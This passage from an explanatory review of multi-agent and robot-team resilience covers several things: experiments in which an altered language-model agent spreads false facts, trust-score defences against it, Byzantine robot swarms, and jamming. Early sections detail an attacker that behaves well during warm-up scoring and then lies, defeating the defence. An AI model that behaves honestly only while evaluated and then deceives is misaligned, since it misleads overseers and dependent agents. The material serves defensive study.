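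Some honest agents then saved the conversations and searched them when answering later questions. Ju and colleagues found that the false fact continued to influence these agents after the chat had ended, so removing the altered agent wouldn't have been enough to end the false fact's influence. Similarly, if the drones repair D's faulty camera, A may still have D's old report that cell 40 is clear and could pass it on to a drone that joins the search later.

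### Testing the defences

Abedini and colleagues' defence gives unreliable agents less influence. A system owner asks questions with known answers and scores each agent on its first response, before it has heard from the others. The owner then shows these trust scores beside the agents' messages and tells the receiving agents to give the scores more weight than the number of agents backing an answer. One version sets the scores with ten warm-up questions and never changes them. Another gives all agents equal scores at the start and updates them on a random fifth of later questions.

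The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the last two columns, the attacker behaved well during the warm-up and started lying afterwards:

| Language model | No defence | Warm-up only | Updates only | Warm-up only, attacker waits | Warm-up and updates, attacker waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 21 | 35 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 5 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
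| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 46 | 17 |

Trust scores usually worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. Fixed scores were far worse than no defence when the attacker waited before lying. The warm-up score is an agent's accuracy squared, so an attacker with a perfect record gets 1, while an honest agent that is right 80% of the time gets 0.64. The system's instructions then lead the receivers to follow the attacker. Later updates to the scores undid much of the damage, but for three of the five models attacks still succeeded more often than with no defence.

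This defence also needs a central owner who knows some of the right answers. A decentralised team would have to base its scores on claims it can check later. For example, C could lower its trust in D after flying over cell 40 and finding that D's report was wrong. This would take time, and it would do little against an agent that lies only in the most important report.

Keeping first opinions private is simpler. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of taking turns. Groups were easiest to mislead when agents answered one after another from the start, because an adversary could influence some of them before they had formed a view. Groups resisted better when everyone gave a first answer independently, and best when agents also saw only the previous round's answers in later rounds, though agreement was slower. Private first answers are not enough by themselves. Abedini and colleagues also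 used them, and an attacker at the hub still succeeded 65% of the time. When most members are well informed, it may be better to keep all answers private and vote, which did as well as debate in Becker and colleagues' tests.

Warning agents that a document may be unreliable can also help. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When every agent had read a false passage, this raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question type, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true or missing. In the number game described earlier, by contrast, a warning about malicious teammates made agreement less likely. Doubting one another may hinder cooperation in a way that doubting a document does not. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues,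 2025) reports a similar trade-off with malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent. The defences it tested reduced the spread but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

Adding an agent to check the others' claims was less successful. In Becker and colleagues' debates, a verifier listed unsupported claims just before the vote. This changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on the ethics questions it lowered accuracy for two of the three models. Becker and colleagues attribute this to timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions. The judge in Hu and colleagues' study had a different problem, because the attackers had selected some of the evidence it checked. An independent check needs information that the source of the claim didn't choose, such as observations from a drone's own flight over cell 40.

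Tracking sources would help most with stored claims. If A's records show which conclusions depend on D, A can withdraw them all once it learns that D was wrong. Source labels could also reveal that several analysts had read the same posts. Hu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, tracing how an agent gets from its evidence to its conclusion, which could expose a link that no report supports.

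## Evidence from physical robots and deployed networks

Experiments with physical robots include radio noise, imperfect sensors and collisions that a simulation may leave out. But the robots need recharging and take time to reset, so researchers usually repeat each condition only a few times.

### Adapting faster with fewer links

In the simulated bandit test, constant sharing sometimes slowed a team's response to a change because every agent relied on the same outdated data. *When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports a related effect in a swarm of 50 Kilobots, small robots with very little memory or computing power. The robots had to agree on the best of several sites. They all initially favoured a blue site of quality 0.6, and then a red site of quality 0.8 appeared.

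Each robot remembers one site and broadcasts that site's location, more often if the site is good. It also regularly picks a random message from those it has received. If that message names a different site, the robot gives up its own choice, listens for further messages and goes to inspect a site that its neighbours recommend. A robot may also switch if it finds a better site itself.

The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* describes six runs in which robots heard only neighbours within 10 centimetres, and six in which every robot could hear every other. The swarm switched to red in all six short-range runs, but did not switch reliably when every robot could hear every other. A run succeeded if, on average, more than 80% of the robots favoured red over the last 10 minutes.

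Suppose a single robot has found the red site. If all 50 robots can hear one another, each of the others picks the red robot's message only about 3% of the time. The red robot receives only messages for blue, so it soon abandons red. But a blue robot that hears only one red neighbour and one blue neighbour is more likely to pick the red message, because the red neighbour broadcasts more often. With short links, a few red robots can therefore win over the robots near them before they meet the majority.

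Talamali and colleagues also found limits to this effect. In their simulations, a very short range slowed the swarm because robots rarely met, and robots with perfect sensors did well without communicating at all. News that needed no vote spread fastest when all the robots were connected. A confirmed sighting of the missing walker is news of this kind, so the six drones would gain nothing from a shorter range. The physical test was also partly virtual, since an augmented-reality system supplied both the sites and the swarm-wide link.

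### Making false reports expensive

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) used up to 24 small wheeled robots to test a defence against false reports. The robots drove over black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white ones, which was 25%. Byzantine robots always reported 0%.

Every robot kept a copy of a blockchain, a shared log whose contents a majority of the robots must agree on. A program stored in the log ran a small economy:

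1. A robot pays tokens to submit an estimate.
2. The program rejects estimates that are too far from the swarm's current one.
3. Robots whose estimates it accepts earn tokens, and the others get nothing back.
4. Every robot also receives a basic income, at longer and longer intervals.

Byzantine robots run out of tokens and can no longer submit anything. With 9 Byzantine robots among the 24, the median error over five physical runs stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of all 24 reports would have been off by about 9 percentage points. The swarm took longer to settle as the number of Byzantine robots rose, because fewer of the estimates it received were usable.

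In the same study, when only eight physical robots with a radio range of 10 centimetres were in the full arena, each was in contact with an average of 0.24 others. The network kept splitting and rejoining, yet the median error stayed below 2.1 points even when a quarter of the robots were Byzantine. However, the share of white tiles never changed, so information that arrived late was still correct.

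Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could get round their program. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in simulation. The program accepts any estimate within 10 points of the current one, and every robot can read that rule. Attackers that reported about 9 points below the current estimate passed the check and pulled the result towards zero. Zhang and Sundaram had warned of the same weakness in rules that ignore values beyond a fixed distance. The defence also failed when half of the original robots were Byzantine and only honest ones joined later. By then the estimate was so low that the program rejected the newcomers' correct reports.

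In Zakir and colleagues' alternative, the robots vote on whom to expel. Each robot lists its suspects, and any robot on at least half of the lists has to leave. A newcomer must submit a set number of valid estimates before it can vote.

In one simulated test, Byzantine robots joined a healthy swarm of 12 in pairs, and each expulsion let in two more. When newcomers had to submit 10 estimates before they could vote, Byzantine robots reached as much as 80% of the swarm but fell below a third after new ones stopped arriving. The swarm still expelled some honest robots under this rule, especially when the attackers were subtle. When newcomers needed only one estimate, Byzantine robots gained votes early and expelled honest robots.

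The physical evidence for this defence is limited to one run with eight robots in each of four conditions. The runs resembled the simulations, but one run per condition is too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

### Checking the signal instead of the message

Both of these defences try to identify liars from the content of their reports, which becomes very hard when most reports are false. Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, used evidence from outside the messages. Five honest robots had to agree on a heading while three malicious robots each transmitted under two extra names, so the honest robots faced nine malicious identities.

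Several identities that share one radio tend to produce similar signals. Each honest robot turned such clues into a series of trust values for every incoming link. Each value had to be only slightly more accurate than a guess. The robot trusted a link only once the series showed, at a chosen confidence level, that its average was above one half. Checking after every new value would normally give a false link many chances to pass by luck, so the method uses a statistical test that allows for repeated checking.

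Kaminsky and colleagues ran 35 trials and replayed the recorded trust values from all of them through both their method and an earlier one:

| | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| False messages accepted per trial | 0 | 70.3 |
| Trust values per link before trusted links connected all honest robots | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Trials that ended within the honest robots' range of headings | 35 | 0 |

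The new method is safer because robots take longer to trust each other. That suits robots that can wait before they cooperate, but it could be a problem for robots that need each other's positions immediately to avoid a crash.

In another test, three robots built a shared map in the form of a neural network while an attacker replaced 90% of the messages on one robot's outgoing links. Without the defence, the map showed an obstacle that didn't exist and obscured a real hazard. With it, a standard measure of the distance between surfaces put the map only 2.3 centimetres from one made without an attack.

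This approach avoids the limits on the number of false senders, but it needs a physical clue for each kind of attack. The mapping test used the rate at which messages arrived. If drone D lied under its own name over its own radio, neither clue would be likely to reveal it.

### Planning when to meet

Some recent trials use plans that allow for loss of contact. In *MoRoCo* (2025), two pairs of robots with short-range radios explored an office of about 1,070 square metres. Each pair had to report to its human operator at least every 300 seconds, and the pairs had to exchange information within 1,800 seconds. The longest gaps between reports were 287 and 263 seconds. The pairs made contact after 1,565 seconds, and only 8.6% of the area was explored by both. Planning achieved joint connectivity but required each pair to make nine return trips.

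In an office trial of *CoCoPlan* (2026), four ground robots completed 11 tasks in 537 seconds with five communication events, although new tasks appeared during the trial. Both trials show that teams can work with rare contact when they choose when to communicate, but a jammer could block contact at those times.

Li and colleagues, whose simulated robots tracked targets among danger zones, also flew small drones that followed ground vehicles. The drones carried out the same manoeuvres as the simulated robots, both after a temporary failure and after permanently losing a radio.

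### Radio underground

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, teams of robots searched underground courses for objects and reported them to a base station. Rock and winding passages cut the radio links for long periods, whereas many simulations model losses as brief and independent.

One remedy was to extend the network with relay radios. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes walking robots that could drop relays when a human supervisor told them to. The robots in *ACHORD* could also drop them without being told. Each robot monitored the weakest link on its best route to the base and dropped a relay when that link became too noisy. It looked for dry, flat ground, preferably at a junction, and could first back up to where the signal was better. If the relay got stuck in its holder, the robot tried to drop another.

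In the first system that Australia's Team CSIRO Data61 built, each relay hop halved the bandwidth, so a four-hop connection had a sixteenth of the original capacity. According to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), the team then focused on robots that could work out of communication range and return to report, though it still deployed relays.

Robots that work out of communication range have to store what they find. ACHORD's robots kept each important message in a queue until the receiver acknowledged it. If an acknowledgement got lost, the robot sent the message again, which does no harm when the message is only a report. A robot that reconnected with a large backlog could flood the network, so the system limited how fast it sent each kind of data. It sent collision warnings separately because they would be useless by the time a queue cleared.

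Teams also needed a rule for when robots should return. In *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), a robot that lost contact with the base for more than 10 minutes retraced its path until the link came back. CSIRO's robots returned once they had gathered enough new information. A time limit keeps the base from waiting indefinitely but can bring a robot back with nothing to report. CSIRO's rule avoids such wasted trips, though the base could wait a long time for a robot that finds little.

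A very slow radio can still be useful if it has a longer range than faster ones. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes robots with three kinds of radio. The one with the longest range carried only 432 bits per second. At that speed, a one-megabyte map would take over five hours to send, but a 20-byte order to return takes less than half a second. Operators used this radio to call back robots that had gone out of range of the faster radios.

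Several teams arrived at similar remedies under realistic conditions, which is good evidence that these remedies are practical. The competition results don't isolate the effect of each remedy, because the teams also differed in their robots, sensors, software and supervisors. The teams also weren't fully decentralised, since they reported to a base and took orders from a person. Their communication was disrupted by rock, which, unlike a jammer, doesn't respond to what the robots do.

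### Drones under jamming

When a drone loses contact with its operator and finishes its task alone, this shows that it can navigate and follow instructions, but not that it can coordinate with other drones. To show coordination, several drones must keep dividing the work among themselves while their links are under attack, which is much harder to do and to prove.

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe software used in the war in Ukraine that lets one operator supervise several drones. The drones exchange information and divide tasks even when jamming disrupts satellite navigation or communications, but the operator still makes the final decision to engage a target. Fink and Westlake report that software from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many under persistent electronic warfare.

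Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves, so they have an interest in presenting them well. The large number is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is the number of missions the software supported, regardless of whether they involved a single drone or several coordinating, whether the drones lost contact, or whether the missions succeeded.

Better records alone would not show how much coordination affects a mission's outcome. Commanders may choose the software for missions where they expect it to work, and a mission can fail because of weather, damage or poor information as well as jamming. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar missions flown with and without coordination. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep their failures secret.

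Fink and Westlake acknowledge, against their commercial interest, that autonomy can't compensate for unreliable information and can speed up the consequences. Once communications fail, there may be little chance to correct false information already on the drones.

Civilian work is at an earlier stage. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IIS are developing a network in which small drones relay messages from one to the next over Bluetooth, without a mobile phone mast. Every few seconds, each drone announces its presence and updates a table of the others it has detected. As of June 2026, the researchers had demonstrated this in simulation and begun laboratory tests, with a prototype due in 2027 (Fraunhofer IIS, *Innovation From Above*, 2026).

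### Partitions in cloud software and a robotaxi stoppage

Ordinary distributed software has a much longer public record of failures than robot teams do. In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (2018), Alquraan and colleagues examined 136 failures caused by partitions in 25 widely used systems. About 80% were catastrophic by their definition. Data loss was the most common result, at 27%, and other failures let two users hold a lock meant for only one. About 90% of the failures were silent, and 21% left damage that outlasted the partition.

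These are percentages of reported failures, and a partition that the software handles correctly rarely leads to a bug report, so they don't show how often partitions cause harm. The study still gives a strong reason to test what happens after a link returns, because restoring the connection doesn't repair corrupted records.

Vehicles that rely on a shared remote service can be delayed when many need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait, which added to the congestion.

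Each car could handle a dark signal by itself, but the fleet's fallback still relied on a central service sized for occasional requests. The incident is therefore relevant to fallback planning, but it provides little evidence about consensus or shared beliefs because the cars weren't trying to coordinate with one another.

### Decentralising only under stress

Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose that robots use a central planner in good conditions and coordinate locally only when central control becomes too resource-intensive or dangerous. Possible triggers include an overloaded planner, a lost link, and signs that an attacker has taken over the planner.

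The system scores each mode and favours the lower score. The score for central control includes a penalty for current stresses, and the score for local control includes the later work of merging the team's information. A margin prevents the team from repeatedly switching between modes. Suppose central control scores 10 plus the penalty, local control scores 16, and the margin is 2. The team switches to local control when the penalty exceeds 8, and returns to central control only when the penalty falls below 4.

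Returning control to the planner is harder to arrange than switching away from it. After an overload, the planner can signal that it is ready. If the robots have lost contact with it, they must decide on their own when to reconnect. If the planner may be under an attacker's control, they also need evidence that they can trust it again.

Zhou and Hunt tested only the overload case, in a simulation that drew planning times and costs from ranges based on earlier benchmarks. The simulation included no robot motion or link failures. As demand rose, the controller switched from an optimal planner to a faster, rougher one and then to local control. It switched back when demand fell, without flipping rapidly between modes.

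They list several open problems. One is the period when some robots have switched and others haven't, so neither set of rules applies to the whole team. If a failing network causes the switch, the two generals' problem makes this period hard to eliminate. The robots' maps and task lists also keep diverging while the team is decentralised, so returning to centralised control takes more work.

### Failure with no broken part

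A team may also fail when nothing obvious triggers a fallback. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that an attacker using AI could combine small, individually normal-looking disturbances to sensors, messages and feedback, and time them for when the team is replanning or handing over tasks. Each agent would act sensibly on the information it had, but the agents' assumptions about one another would no longer match.

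Suppose the six drones are redividing the hillside after a partition. An attacker delays A's message that it is giving up cell 40 and slightly shifts C's reported position. D leaves the cell to A, and A leaves it to C because C appears to be closest, so no drone searches it even though all the drones and radios work.

Imani and Lan present an argument but no experiments. Simulations by Glinton and colleagues support the part about timing, as false readings did the most damage just before a decision. The claim that an adaptive attacker could combine several kinds of disturbance to cause a sudden collapse still needs to be tested separately.

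Such attacks may be hard to find in field records, because investigators would see working drones and plausible messages and could easily blame the failure on bad luck. They would have a better chance with a shared, tamper-resistant log like the one Strobel and colleagues' robots kept. The log preserves the messages robots submit to it, and investigators can read it from a single surviving robot.
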